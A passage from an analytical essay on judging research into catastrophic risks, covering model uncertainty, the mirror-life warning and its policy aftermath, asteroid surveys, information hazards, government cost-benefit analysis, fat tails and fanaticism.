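| Original guesses | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Each guess three times too high | 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.02% |
| Each guess three times too low | 90% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

The highest result is 729 times the lowest. If the errors were independent, some would probably cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 7 instead of 27. But the same enthusiastic person often supplies all three guesses, so they may well all be too high.

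The factors can also depend on one another. Thorstad criticises the biosecurity model for estimating the number of catastrophes separately from the number of lives lost in each, although a riskier world has fewer future lives to lose. In the example above, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of remedy. Officials have an 18% chance of adopting a cheap one that removes 2% of the risk, and a 2% chance of adopting a drastic one that removes 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but the overall reduction is now 0.17% instead of 0.6%, because officials mostly adopt the remedy that does little. If they were more likely to adopt the more effective remedy, with the same averages, the reduction would be above 0.6%.

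An institute should count only findings that nobody else would have made in time. If another group would have published the same result before it mattered, F is close to zero, however good the work is. The model also ignores the cost of the action. A reduction of 0.6% is more than half of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie hoped to get for $250 billion. A small institute could achieve that only by persuading others to spend a great deal or give something up, and a fair estimate of its cost-effectiveness would include some of their costs.

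### Research that could change a decision

Decision theorists define the value of information as the difference between how well someone can expect to do with it and without it. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the information has no value for that decision.

Suppose officials must decide whether to allow an industrial process that would bring $10 billion of benefits but has a 0.5% chance of also doing $1 trillion of damage. Allowing it is worth $10 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion on average, and forbidding it is worth nothing, so without more information they should allow it. A study that always gave the right answer would let them forbid the process if it was dangerous and allow it otherwise, which is worth 99.5% of $10 billion, or $9.95 billion, on average. The study is therefore worth up to $4.95 billion.

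If the chance of danger is 2%, allowing the process would lose $10 billion on average, so officials should forbid it. A perfect study would then be worth $9.8 billion, all from the 98% chance that it would show the process is safe and officials could allow it.

Real studies miss some dangers, and such a study can be worth less where danger is more likely, which a funder might not expect. Suppose a study would detect only half of all real dangers but would never raise a false alarm. If the chance of danger is 0.5%, the study is worth about $2.5 billion, half as much as the perfect study. If the chance is 2%, it is worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave about a 1% chance of danger, and officials should still forbid the process.

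A is also zero if officials would allow the process whatever the study found, perhaps because a rival country is about to use it. The research might still be worth doing as science, or it might persuade voters or a later government. But whoever proposes it should be able to say who would act differently, how, and after which result.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life is probably the best recent example of researchers finding a hazard early. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth nearly always uses the same form of each, so proteins contain left-handed amino acids and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

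Natural defences might not work well against a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, and so do the viruses and other predators that limit wild bacteria. If both defences failed, a mirror bacterium that escaped or someone released might spread like an invasive species. In the worst case, it would cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment.

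Scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The European Union, the United States and China later funded projects on mirror life anyway, some as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. They also published a 300-page technical report in support. Two of the group wrote for Think Global Health that scientists might be able to build mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, and that some of the 38 had spent years working towards it. One co-author, the immunologist Mark Davis, told Stanford University (2024) that "by thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely".

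The response was unusually quick. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers who had met at Asilomar in California signed a statement against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the National Academies also held meetings or talks, and several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's policy brief *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before anyone could create such an organism.

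The most concrete step came on 20 July 2026, when a United States Government (2026) policy on high-risk biology prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that receive federal money for biology and might do such research must also report it when the funding comes from elsewhere. But the policy says that stopping privately funded work will require further legislation, and federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules. In September, a Chinese news report, *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (Huxiu, 2026), noted that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

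In November RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which explains the science and the possible routes to creating a mirror organism. It gives a horizon of 10 to 30 years, the same as the scientists gave two years earlier. *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells* (Frueh, 2026) reports that a team at the University of Minnesota has announced simple artificial cells, of the ordinary rather than the mirror kind, that feed, grow and reproduce. In the spring of 2025, the scientists behind the warning could still say that nobody had started up an ordinary bacterium from entirely nonliving parts. The Minnesota cells are much simpler than a bacterium, but they are a step towards building one, and that route could also lead to mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* adds that AI may lower some of the technical hurdles, so it would be unwise to treat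 ten years as a guaranteed minimum.

### Doubts about the danger and the ban

One expert told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that the threat deserved no serious attention because nobody had come close to making mirror life. But the warning was meant to be early, and the people who issued it also say that nobody can make mirror life yet. A better objection comes from Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, who grants that a mirror bacterium might evade biological recognition but says that nobody knows whether it would be viable or competitive outside carefully controlled conditions.

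The National Academies report says that the concerns "remain hypothetical" and describes the main problem as uncertainty. A mirror cell would probably struggle in the wild because it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary organisms live on. The report also says that testing whether it would resist natural threats would require a working mirror organism, which nobody has. A ban would therefore prevent the experiment that could best settle the dispute between the sceptics and the worried scientists. Researchers can test individual mirror molecules safely, and the scientists who issued the warning say that such experiments suggest immune systems do not easily recognise them, though weak immune recognition is only part of the case for a worldwide catastrophe.

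The disagreement over what to restrict is more practical. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules that might lead to new medicines. He says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early in comments quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

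The scientists who warned about mirror cells agree that research on individual mirror molecules should continue, since these cannot reproduce. But better mirror molecules also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning only the last step would hinder medicine very little but may come too late to stop someone who already has all the parts. Banning earlier steps would work better but hinder medicine more. Where to draw the line is therefore worth further study, and it is one of the few questions here on which research could clearly change a decision.

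### What the mirror-life warning achieved

The warning has already passed the model's first two steps, since the researchers produced a relevant finding and people acted on it. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Scientists who had wanted to build one gave up the goal, which is strong evidence that they took the argument seriously.

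It is much harder to say how much of the risk this removed. Suppose the chance of someone creating mirror life by 2055 would have been 20%, and the warning lowers it to 15%, a relative reduction of 25%. But someone else might have raised the alarm in time as the technology came closer. If there was an 80% chance of that, we should credit the 2024 warning with only a fifth of the reduction, or a relative reduction of 5%. The failure of the 1992 warning suggests that 80% may be too high.

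These numbers are only illustrations, but they show where the sceptics' doubts matter. If a mirror organism would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the original risk was 2%, and a 5% relative reduction lowers that risk by 1 in 1,000. If the chance is only 0.1%, the same relative reduction lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Someone can agree that the warning changed what scientists do and still think it prevented very little expected harm.

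The scientists who stopped are also not the people most likely to misuse the technology. The researchers who issued the warning admit that once mirror bacteria become feasible, it would be hard to stop a determined person from making them. Voluntary restraint helps mainly by delaying that point, and how long it can do so depends on progress in neighbouring fields, where work continues.

Mirror life was also an unusually easy hazard to act on. Few people were working on it, no industry depended on it, and researchers can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell. Firms would resist far more if they were asked to give up a profitable technology. It would be a mistake to set F and A close to 1 for other research because of this one success. People remember this warning because it succeeded, and there is no list of ignored reports to compare it with.

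It does, however, support organised study over scattered warnings. The 2024 group included immunologists, ecologists, synthetic biologists and security specialists, so critics could not dismiss them as outsiders. They also had enough time to write 300 pages, and a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, held further meetings on the subject. This shows that a temporary group with a narrow question can do well, but it is weaker evidence about how a permanent institute covering every existential risk would do.

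### Asteroid surveys

In 1998, NASA set itself ten years to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. It reached the target around 2011, after spending roughly $70 million. According to Ord's *The Precipice*, astronomers have found about 95% of those between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and almost all the larger ones. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

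Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. For the next century, he puts it at 1 in 120,000, because only the 5% that astronomers have not found could still hit us unexpectedly. The survey lowered the estimate by a factor of 20 but did not reduce the actual danger, since the asteroids it found were already going to miss us.

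The survey was worth doing because it might have found one that was going to hit. Before it began, there was about a 1 in 6,000 chance that such an asteroid was on its way. Suppose the survey had a 90% chance of finding it, people had a 50% chance of deflecting it with enough warning, and an impact would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. The survey then saved (1 ÷ 6,000) × 0.9 × 0.5 × 800 million = 60,000 lives in expectation, at a little under $1,200 each. This leaves out the cost of a deflection mission, which people would have paid only if they found an asteroid to deflect.

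Thorstad reports that Greaves and MacAskill estimated a far lower cost for early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, at 14 cents per expected life saved. At that rate, $70 million would have to save 500 million expected lives, which is possible only if the estimate counts future generations as well as people alive today.

The calculation assumes an impact large enough to cause extinction, a chance of preventing it, and a very long future. Ord puts the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting Earth at 1 in 1.5 million per century. If the survey and a deflection mission together remove 45% of that risk, as above, and one such impact in six would end humanity, the risk of extinction falls by 5 in 100 million. Multiplying that by Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives gives 500 million lives saved in expectation, at 14 cents each. Other combinations of assumptions would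 give the same answer.

If humanity has only a 1 in a million chance of reaching Bostrom's future, the expected future is 10<sup>10</sup> lives and the survey's cost rises to about $140,000 per life. That figure counts only extinction-level impacts. Smaller impacts are much more likely, so the survey still looks like good value even without the estimate of 14 cents per life.

Few other hazards are as easy to study as large asteroids. Astronomers can count them and estimate how many they have missed from how often a telescope picks up one already in the catalogue. Their orbits follow well-understood laws, so a discovery can lead to a reliable forecast decades ahead. Observing an asteroid does not change its course, and no company profits from letting it hit. In the example, the survey and the deflection mission would remove 45% of the risk, 75 times as much as the 0.6% in the first calculation.

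By contrast, nobody can list the ways AI or an engineered disease might cause a disaster and check that the list is 95% complete. People also respond to what researchers find, sometimes by hiding what they are doing. The asteroid survey shows that studying a rare catastrophe can be cheap and sensible, but we can't use its cost per life saved to estimate what an institute would achieve against hazards that people create.

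### When research makes things worse

The model subtracts backfire at the end, but many proposals leave it out. Omitting it is risky when the expected benefit is small. If a programme would lower a risk by 0.6%, a 1 in 100 chance that it makes the hazard 60% worse cancels the benefit. Nobody can be very confident that research on how to cause a catastrophe has less than a 1 in 100 chance of backfiring.

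An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a weapon. A warning without instructions can also do harm by drawing attention to a danger. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of the group that became the al-Qaeda most people know, wrote that they had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy these were to make. Officials had meant those statements to alert the public. The Atlantic published the memo in 2004, after a journalist bought one of the group's computers in Kabul.

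Not all imitators are terrorists. A government that hears of a dangerous new technology may start its own programme in case a rival has one, and ambitious scientists may find a forbidden subject exciting. (Some critics of the AI safety movement similarly accuse it of having sped AI up.)

The mirror-life group accepted some of this risk when they published. A vague warning would probably have persuaded nobody, as in 1992, and other scientists needed a detailed argument to check. Nobody would be able to build a mirror organism for years, so the group had time to promote restraint before anyone could misuse the idea. But the report will still be available when the technology is ready. Publication was right if it did more to help people prevent mirror life than to interest people in making it. The absence of any known project is mildly encouraging, although someone who planned to misuse mirror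 life would be unlikely to say so.

Research can also give false reassurance. Suppose a hazard is real and, without a study, officials have a 10% chance of taking precautions that would remove 20% of the risk. If a study has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the hazard, and officials would then drop the precautions, the loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1% of the risk. This reduces the benefit in the first example from 0.6% to 0.5%. But if officials were certain to take the precautions anyway, the loss would be 1%, and the study would do more harm than good unless it led them to do something better.

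A correct result can also mislead people if they apply it too widely. NASA's survey of large asteroids provides almost no information about small ones. In 2013 an object about 20 metres across that nobody had detected in advance exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people.

Finally, officials may respond to a real hazard with bad rules. The American policy that covers mirror life also forbids federal funding for experiments that make ordinary pathogens more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such work, told reporters that the policy could be both too loose and too strict. According to Huxiu, 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 will remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function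 Policy* (2026) reports a wider worry that restrictions meant to prevent a pandemic could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Keeping research secret avoids some of these harms but creates others. Outsiders found the gaps in the collider safety arguments because the physicists had published their reasoning. In a secret report, the mistakes would have remained. For dangerous subjects, an institute can publish its conclusions and let a small group of outside experts check the details in private. It should make that arrangement before the work starts, because the details can't be made secret again once they are out.

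## Weighing cost against benefit for people alive today

Someone who counts only people alive today can still judge efforts to prevent catastrophes by their costs and benefits. Governments already spend a great deal to prevent deaths from road accidents and pollution. They could judge a programme against pandemics the same way they judge a crash barrier, by asking whether it saves enough lives for the money.

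Many people care little about the distant future. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved a century from now at 8% a year. At those rates, saving one life now is worth as much as saving 87 in 20 years, or 2,200 in a century. An argument about the next million years will not persuade people who think this way.

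### Posner and Baum

The American judge Richard Posner made an early version of the argument in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains his method. Posner divided the amount spent each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. This gives the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. Posner concluded that we should spend more if the real probability is much higher.

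For example, governments were spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner supposed that an asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people, and valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. The spending would match the expected annual loss only if the chance of such an impact were about 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times as high.

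Parson agreed that asteroids deserved more money but criticised the method because it compares total spending with the total risk. Spending should depend on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. The right amount to spend is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however large the expected loss, and a small budget is enough if a cheap measure can eliminate it.

Baum extended Posner's argument in a survey of hazards ranging from pandemics to hostile aliens. Nearly all of them could strike soon, so preventing them would help people alive today. Many precautions also have unrelated benefits. Better public health, for example, reduces ordinary disease. Baum concluded that one or both of these reasons could justify most of the useful actions. The exceptions are mostly measures that demand a large sacrifice, such as giving up a technology or building advanced refuges. These may make sense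 only for the sake of the far future.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley (2024) give the most detailed version of the cost-benefit argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and ask how much the US government should pay to make one less likely.

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if a catastrophe killed at least 5 billion, any given person's chance of dying in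 it would be at least 5/9. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe this decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

This calculation needs the risk of death, which Ord's figures don't quite measure, because an existential catastrophe could be a permanent tyranny that leaves most people alive. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than the study they cite suggests. On the other hand, they leave out engineered plagues that would kill 5 billion people without permanently ending civilisation.

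They then list measures the government could fund for ten years, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. The total cost is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.

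The value of a statistical life is a way to price small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Agencies estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

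| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | About 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | Listed costs, rounded up | $400 billion |

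Most of these choices are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a life in the official range and the highest discount rate that the government's regulatory office recommends. They also assume that taxpayers pay everything at the start and get the whole benefit at the end. They calculate that Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. The package therefore still passes the cost-benefit test when benefits to people born later are excluded.

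### The judgement behind the 0.1 points

The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 400 ÷ 646 × 0.1, or about 0.06 percentage points. If only Americans already alive count, it needs to cut the risk by about 0.08 points. The benefit depends only on the size of the cut, so Ord's 17% does not appear in the table. His estimates matter only for judging whether a cut of 0.1 points is plausible.

Shulman and Thornley say that they don't have space to defend the 0.1 figure fully, and offer a thought experiment instead. They imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours, which vary in whatever we are uncertain about. The variation matches the evidence, so if there is a 55% chance that the next president will be a Democrat, 55% of the worlds will have one. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call this "a low bar".

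On Ord's figures, a catastrophe would happen in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to prevent it in one of them. It doesn't seem absurd to me that it could, but the thought experiment gives no reason to believe that it would.

If the true risk is ten times lower, fewer than two worlds in 1,000 face a catastrophe, and the package would have to save about a third of those to break even.

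Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. With the main official value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would then be more than 20 times the cost. But a cut that large would remove over a quarter of the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war within ten years, which is very optimistic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the biosecurity spending they considered would cut extinction risk by only 1%, though extinction risk is harder to reduce.

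### Strong and weak measures in one package

Toby Ord raised another problem in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the chapter, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. A package can pass the test on average even if some of its parts waste money. Officials should fund each part only as far as its own benefits exceed its costs, so they might fund much less than $400 billion.

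The listed costs make it possible to check each hazard separately, with the same values as in the main calculation:

| Hazard | Cost over ten years | Risk this decade, from Ord's figures | Share of that risk the spending must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $299.6 billion | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |

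Pandemic measures take up 94% of the money and have to remove about a seventh of the risk from engineered pandemics, which is a demanding requirement. However, Shulman and Thornley also defend them on separate grounds. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event, but it justifies the spending as protection against ordinary pandemics.

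The measures against AI and nuclear war would be worth their cost even if they had only a very small effect. It is less clear that they would have even that effect, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. That disagreement is a reason to fund research before funding anything expensive.

The value of each measure also depends on the others. In an example from the chapter, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. According to a research summary from the American Economic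 Association, people may also be willing to pay less for asteroid defence once they have dealt with climate change.

Ord also doubted that the argument would work outside the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people to benefit, and its government values a life at about £2 million. He estimated that the package would fail there by a factor of 25. His estimate is too pessimistic, because the benefits in the American calculation comfortably exceeded the cost, and that calculation used $7 million per life, not $11.8 million. If £2 million is about $2.5 million, the British benefits are worth roughly a ninth of the cost, so the package still clearly fails. Thornley replied that the assumptions were conservative and that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone.

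### Whether longtermism asks too much

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on its best-known argument, which treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Many people reject that premise. The argument also goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. On Bostrom's figures, for example, reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, and a government that believed this could defend almost any tax.

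Shulman and Thornley write that such a government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and stay in office.

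They also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass it. The main exception is refuges, which would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover. For refuges, they would let citizens' moral commitments count. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

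Ord replied that longtermists need not call for excessive spending. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand, just as someone can value foreigners equally without wanting to spend the whole budget on them. Ord's long-term spending target in *The Precipice* was perhaps 1% of world output. That is about five times the share of American output that the package would take, but it would not be ruinous. He also defended politicians who lead voters on moral questions, as some did in ending slavery.

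Thornley agreed that longtermists may try to persuade the public. But he pointed out that a government can't use the more moderate arguments to work out how much risk reduction it should expect for each $1 billion. This seems right. Once a longtermist accepts a limit on sacrifice, the budget depends on that limit rather than on the enormous value of the future. The dispute matters less for a research centre, because its budget is not an extreme burden under either view. It mainly affects what the centre should study, and refuges would be a lower priority if only people alive today count.

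### A research centre costing $50 million

Suppose a centre costs $50 million in all and studies a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 5 million. If the centre reduces that risk by 0.6% in relative terms, as in the earlier example of research, officials and remedies, it averts 30,000 expected deaths at about $1,700 each, before discounting.

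If each of the three guesses behind the 0.6% is three times too high, the reduction is 27 times smaller. The centre then averts about 1,100 expected deaths at $45,000 each. This easily passes a government's test, since $45,000 is less than a hundredth of $7 million.

But governments usually count only their own citizens. Americans would make up about one in 27 of the dead, so the cost per American death averted is about $45,000 with the original guesses and $1.2 million with the lower ones, and both figures still pass the cost-benefit test. For Britain, the lower guesses give a cost of about $6 million per British death averted, well above the official value of a life. A small country may therefore need to count foreigners' lives, or share the cost with other countries, before it can justify such a centre.

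A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has a stricter standard. The charity evaluator GiveWell says in *Our Top Charities* that its four recommended programmes each save a life for about $3,500 to $5,500. They provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccination. The centre is more cost-effective than these programmes at $1,700 per death averted, but far less so at $45,000. To match them, it needs a relative reduction of about 0.2% to 0.3%. If each of the three guesses is 40% too high, the reduction is about 0.22%, and the centre loses most or all of its advantage.

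The $1,700 also leaves out what officials would spend on acting on the research. In the example, there is a 3% chance that the research produces a relevant finding and officials act on it. If acting costs $10 billion, that adds $300 million to the expected cost and raises the cost per death averted to about $12,000, or about $75,000 with the lower guesses. A government would accept either figure, but the charities avert deaths for less and have many high-quality studies supporting their work. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore choose the centre only if they have good reason to expect cheap remedies or an unusually large reduction in risk.

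### Using small risks to value mass death

The usual value of a statistical life is reasonable to use here, even though agencies work it out from small risks to individuals and the hazard could kill billions. The package would reduce each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, at a cost of about $1,200 per person, and people make similar trade-offs when they choose a car or a job. Parson notes that in standard economic models the value of a life is roughly constant for risks below about 1 in 1,000, a range that includes this reduction.

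When the chance of a disaster was below one in a million, Posner valued each life at $50,000, far below the conventional figure. He counted 6 billion deaths and doubled the total to allow for future lives, which put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. For the Brookhaven collider, he assumed a 1 in 10 million annual chance of disaster, which he interpolated from the physicists' upper bounds. Over ten years, this risk cost about $500 million, which turned the collider's expected net benefit of $400 million into a loss of $100 million. With a conventional value of life, the loss would have been many times larger. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the lower value persuasive. For example, people ignore some tiny risks but overestimate others that they dread.

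The method also doesn't account for the deaths happening together. It gives the same value to saving 181,500 people from scattered accidents as to a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 181.5 million from a single disaster. Survivors of the disaster would also lose their families, hospitals and food supply, which is a reason to place a higher value on preventing it. Shulman and Thornley add that death in a plague or nuclear winter would be especially unpleasant, and that British and American officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer for similar reasons.

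The case for the package is weaker under a different official measure, which puts a value on each year of healthy life. If a year is worth $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion under the cautious assumptions, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, it is worth about half its cost. Shulman and Thornley reasonably object that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and that nobody has updated it for inflation. Even so, whether the package's benefits comfortably exceed its cost depends on which measure the government chooses.

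### Discounting slow results

The discount rate matters moderately over ten years. A rate of 7% roughly halves the benefit, while 3% reduces it by about a quarter. The rate matters more for a research centre whose findings may take decades to prevent anything. If the benefit arrives after 30 years, a 3% rate raises the centre's cost per death averted from $1,700 to about $4,000, which is close to that of the best charities. A 7% rate raises it to almost $13,000.

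A donor could invest $50 million now and buy far more mosquito nets in 30 years, which is a reason to discount future benefits even if later deaths matter as much as earlier ones. Even at a 7% discount rate, the lower guesses give a cost of about $340,000 per death averted worldwide, so discounting alone would not make the centre fail a government's test.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the sum

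Adding up expected losses works well if the probabilities fall much faster than the losses grow. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 0.001% chance of losing $100 trillion. The expected losses are $100 billion, $10 billion and $1 billion, so an analyst can safely ignore larger losses. But if the probabilities are 10%, 2% and 0.4%, the expected losses are $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion. If this pattern continues, the total has no limit, and the analyst's estimate depends on where they stop counting.

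A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that disasters outside our experience tend to have fat tails, because we can never learn from limited data exactly how unlikely the extremes are. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, if the world acted only gradually. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

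Standard economic models also assume that an extra dollar matters more to people as they become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption gives infinite expected value to slightly more consumption after a disaster. This result, known as the Dismal Theorem, seems to imply that society should give up almost everything today as insurance. Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a finite price on the loss of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life. The result then depends heavily on that price and on how far into the tail the analyst looks, which can matter more than the discount rate.

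Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a fuller paper, Nordhaus explains that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. *Testing the dismal theorem* later applied statistical tests to climate damage estimates from three economic models. Estimates from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it for low discount rates and most statistical methods. Previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

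If only people alive today count, the possible loss is limited by the number of people who could die. At $7 million per life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of about $2.3 quadrillion, so eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of that would be worth about $2.3 billion. Weitzman's argument is then a good reason to include the worst cases in the calculation, but it does not justify unlimited spending. If the people who might live over the next billion years also count, the possible loss is so large that even a minute probability can decide the result.

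## Judging arguments that rest on very small probabilities

Suppose a charity must choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives. The gamble's expected value is 10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 billion, lives. Anyone who ranks options by expected value should take it, even if the alternative were saving a billion people for certain. Yet it will almost certainly save nobody. If all 8 billion people on Earth each took a separate gamble of this kind, the chance that any of them won would be about 1 in 12 billion.

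Decision theorists use the word fanaticism for the view that a gamble with a large enough prize is better than a certain alternative, however good the alternative and however small the chance of winning. Bostrom made the view look ridiculous in his 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal does not believe him, but if Pascal puts the chance at 1 in a quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth to make handing it over the better choice.

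Bostrom valued a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> cut in existential risk at far more than a billion lives. A funder may reasonably wonder whether the case for research on existential risk depends on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes.

### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, grants that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. They would presumably then give up another millionth of their chance for a vastly larger number of lives, and so on. After about 46 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is down to 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If every trade is an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last gamble is better than saving one life for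 certain.

Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion must turn down one of the trades that lead to it, refusing to give up a millionth of their chance however many extra lives they are offered. Wilkinson admits that some people will consider this a minor drawback, so he adds others.

One problem is that your preference can depend on the scale of the choice. Suppose you would take a one-in-a-million chance of saving some enormous number of people over saving one person for certain, but would never take such a chance over saving 1,000, however many people it might save. If both numbers of people in the first choice are multiplied by 1,000, your preference reverses, even though the odds are the same and each life still counts equally. You could avoid the reversal by refusing the gamble even against the smallest certain benefit. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, a tiny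 difference in probability has to matter more than any difference in the number of lives saved.

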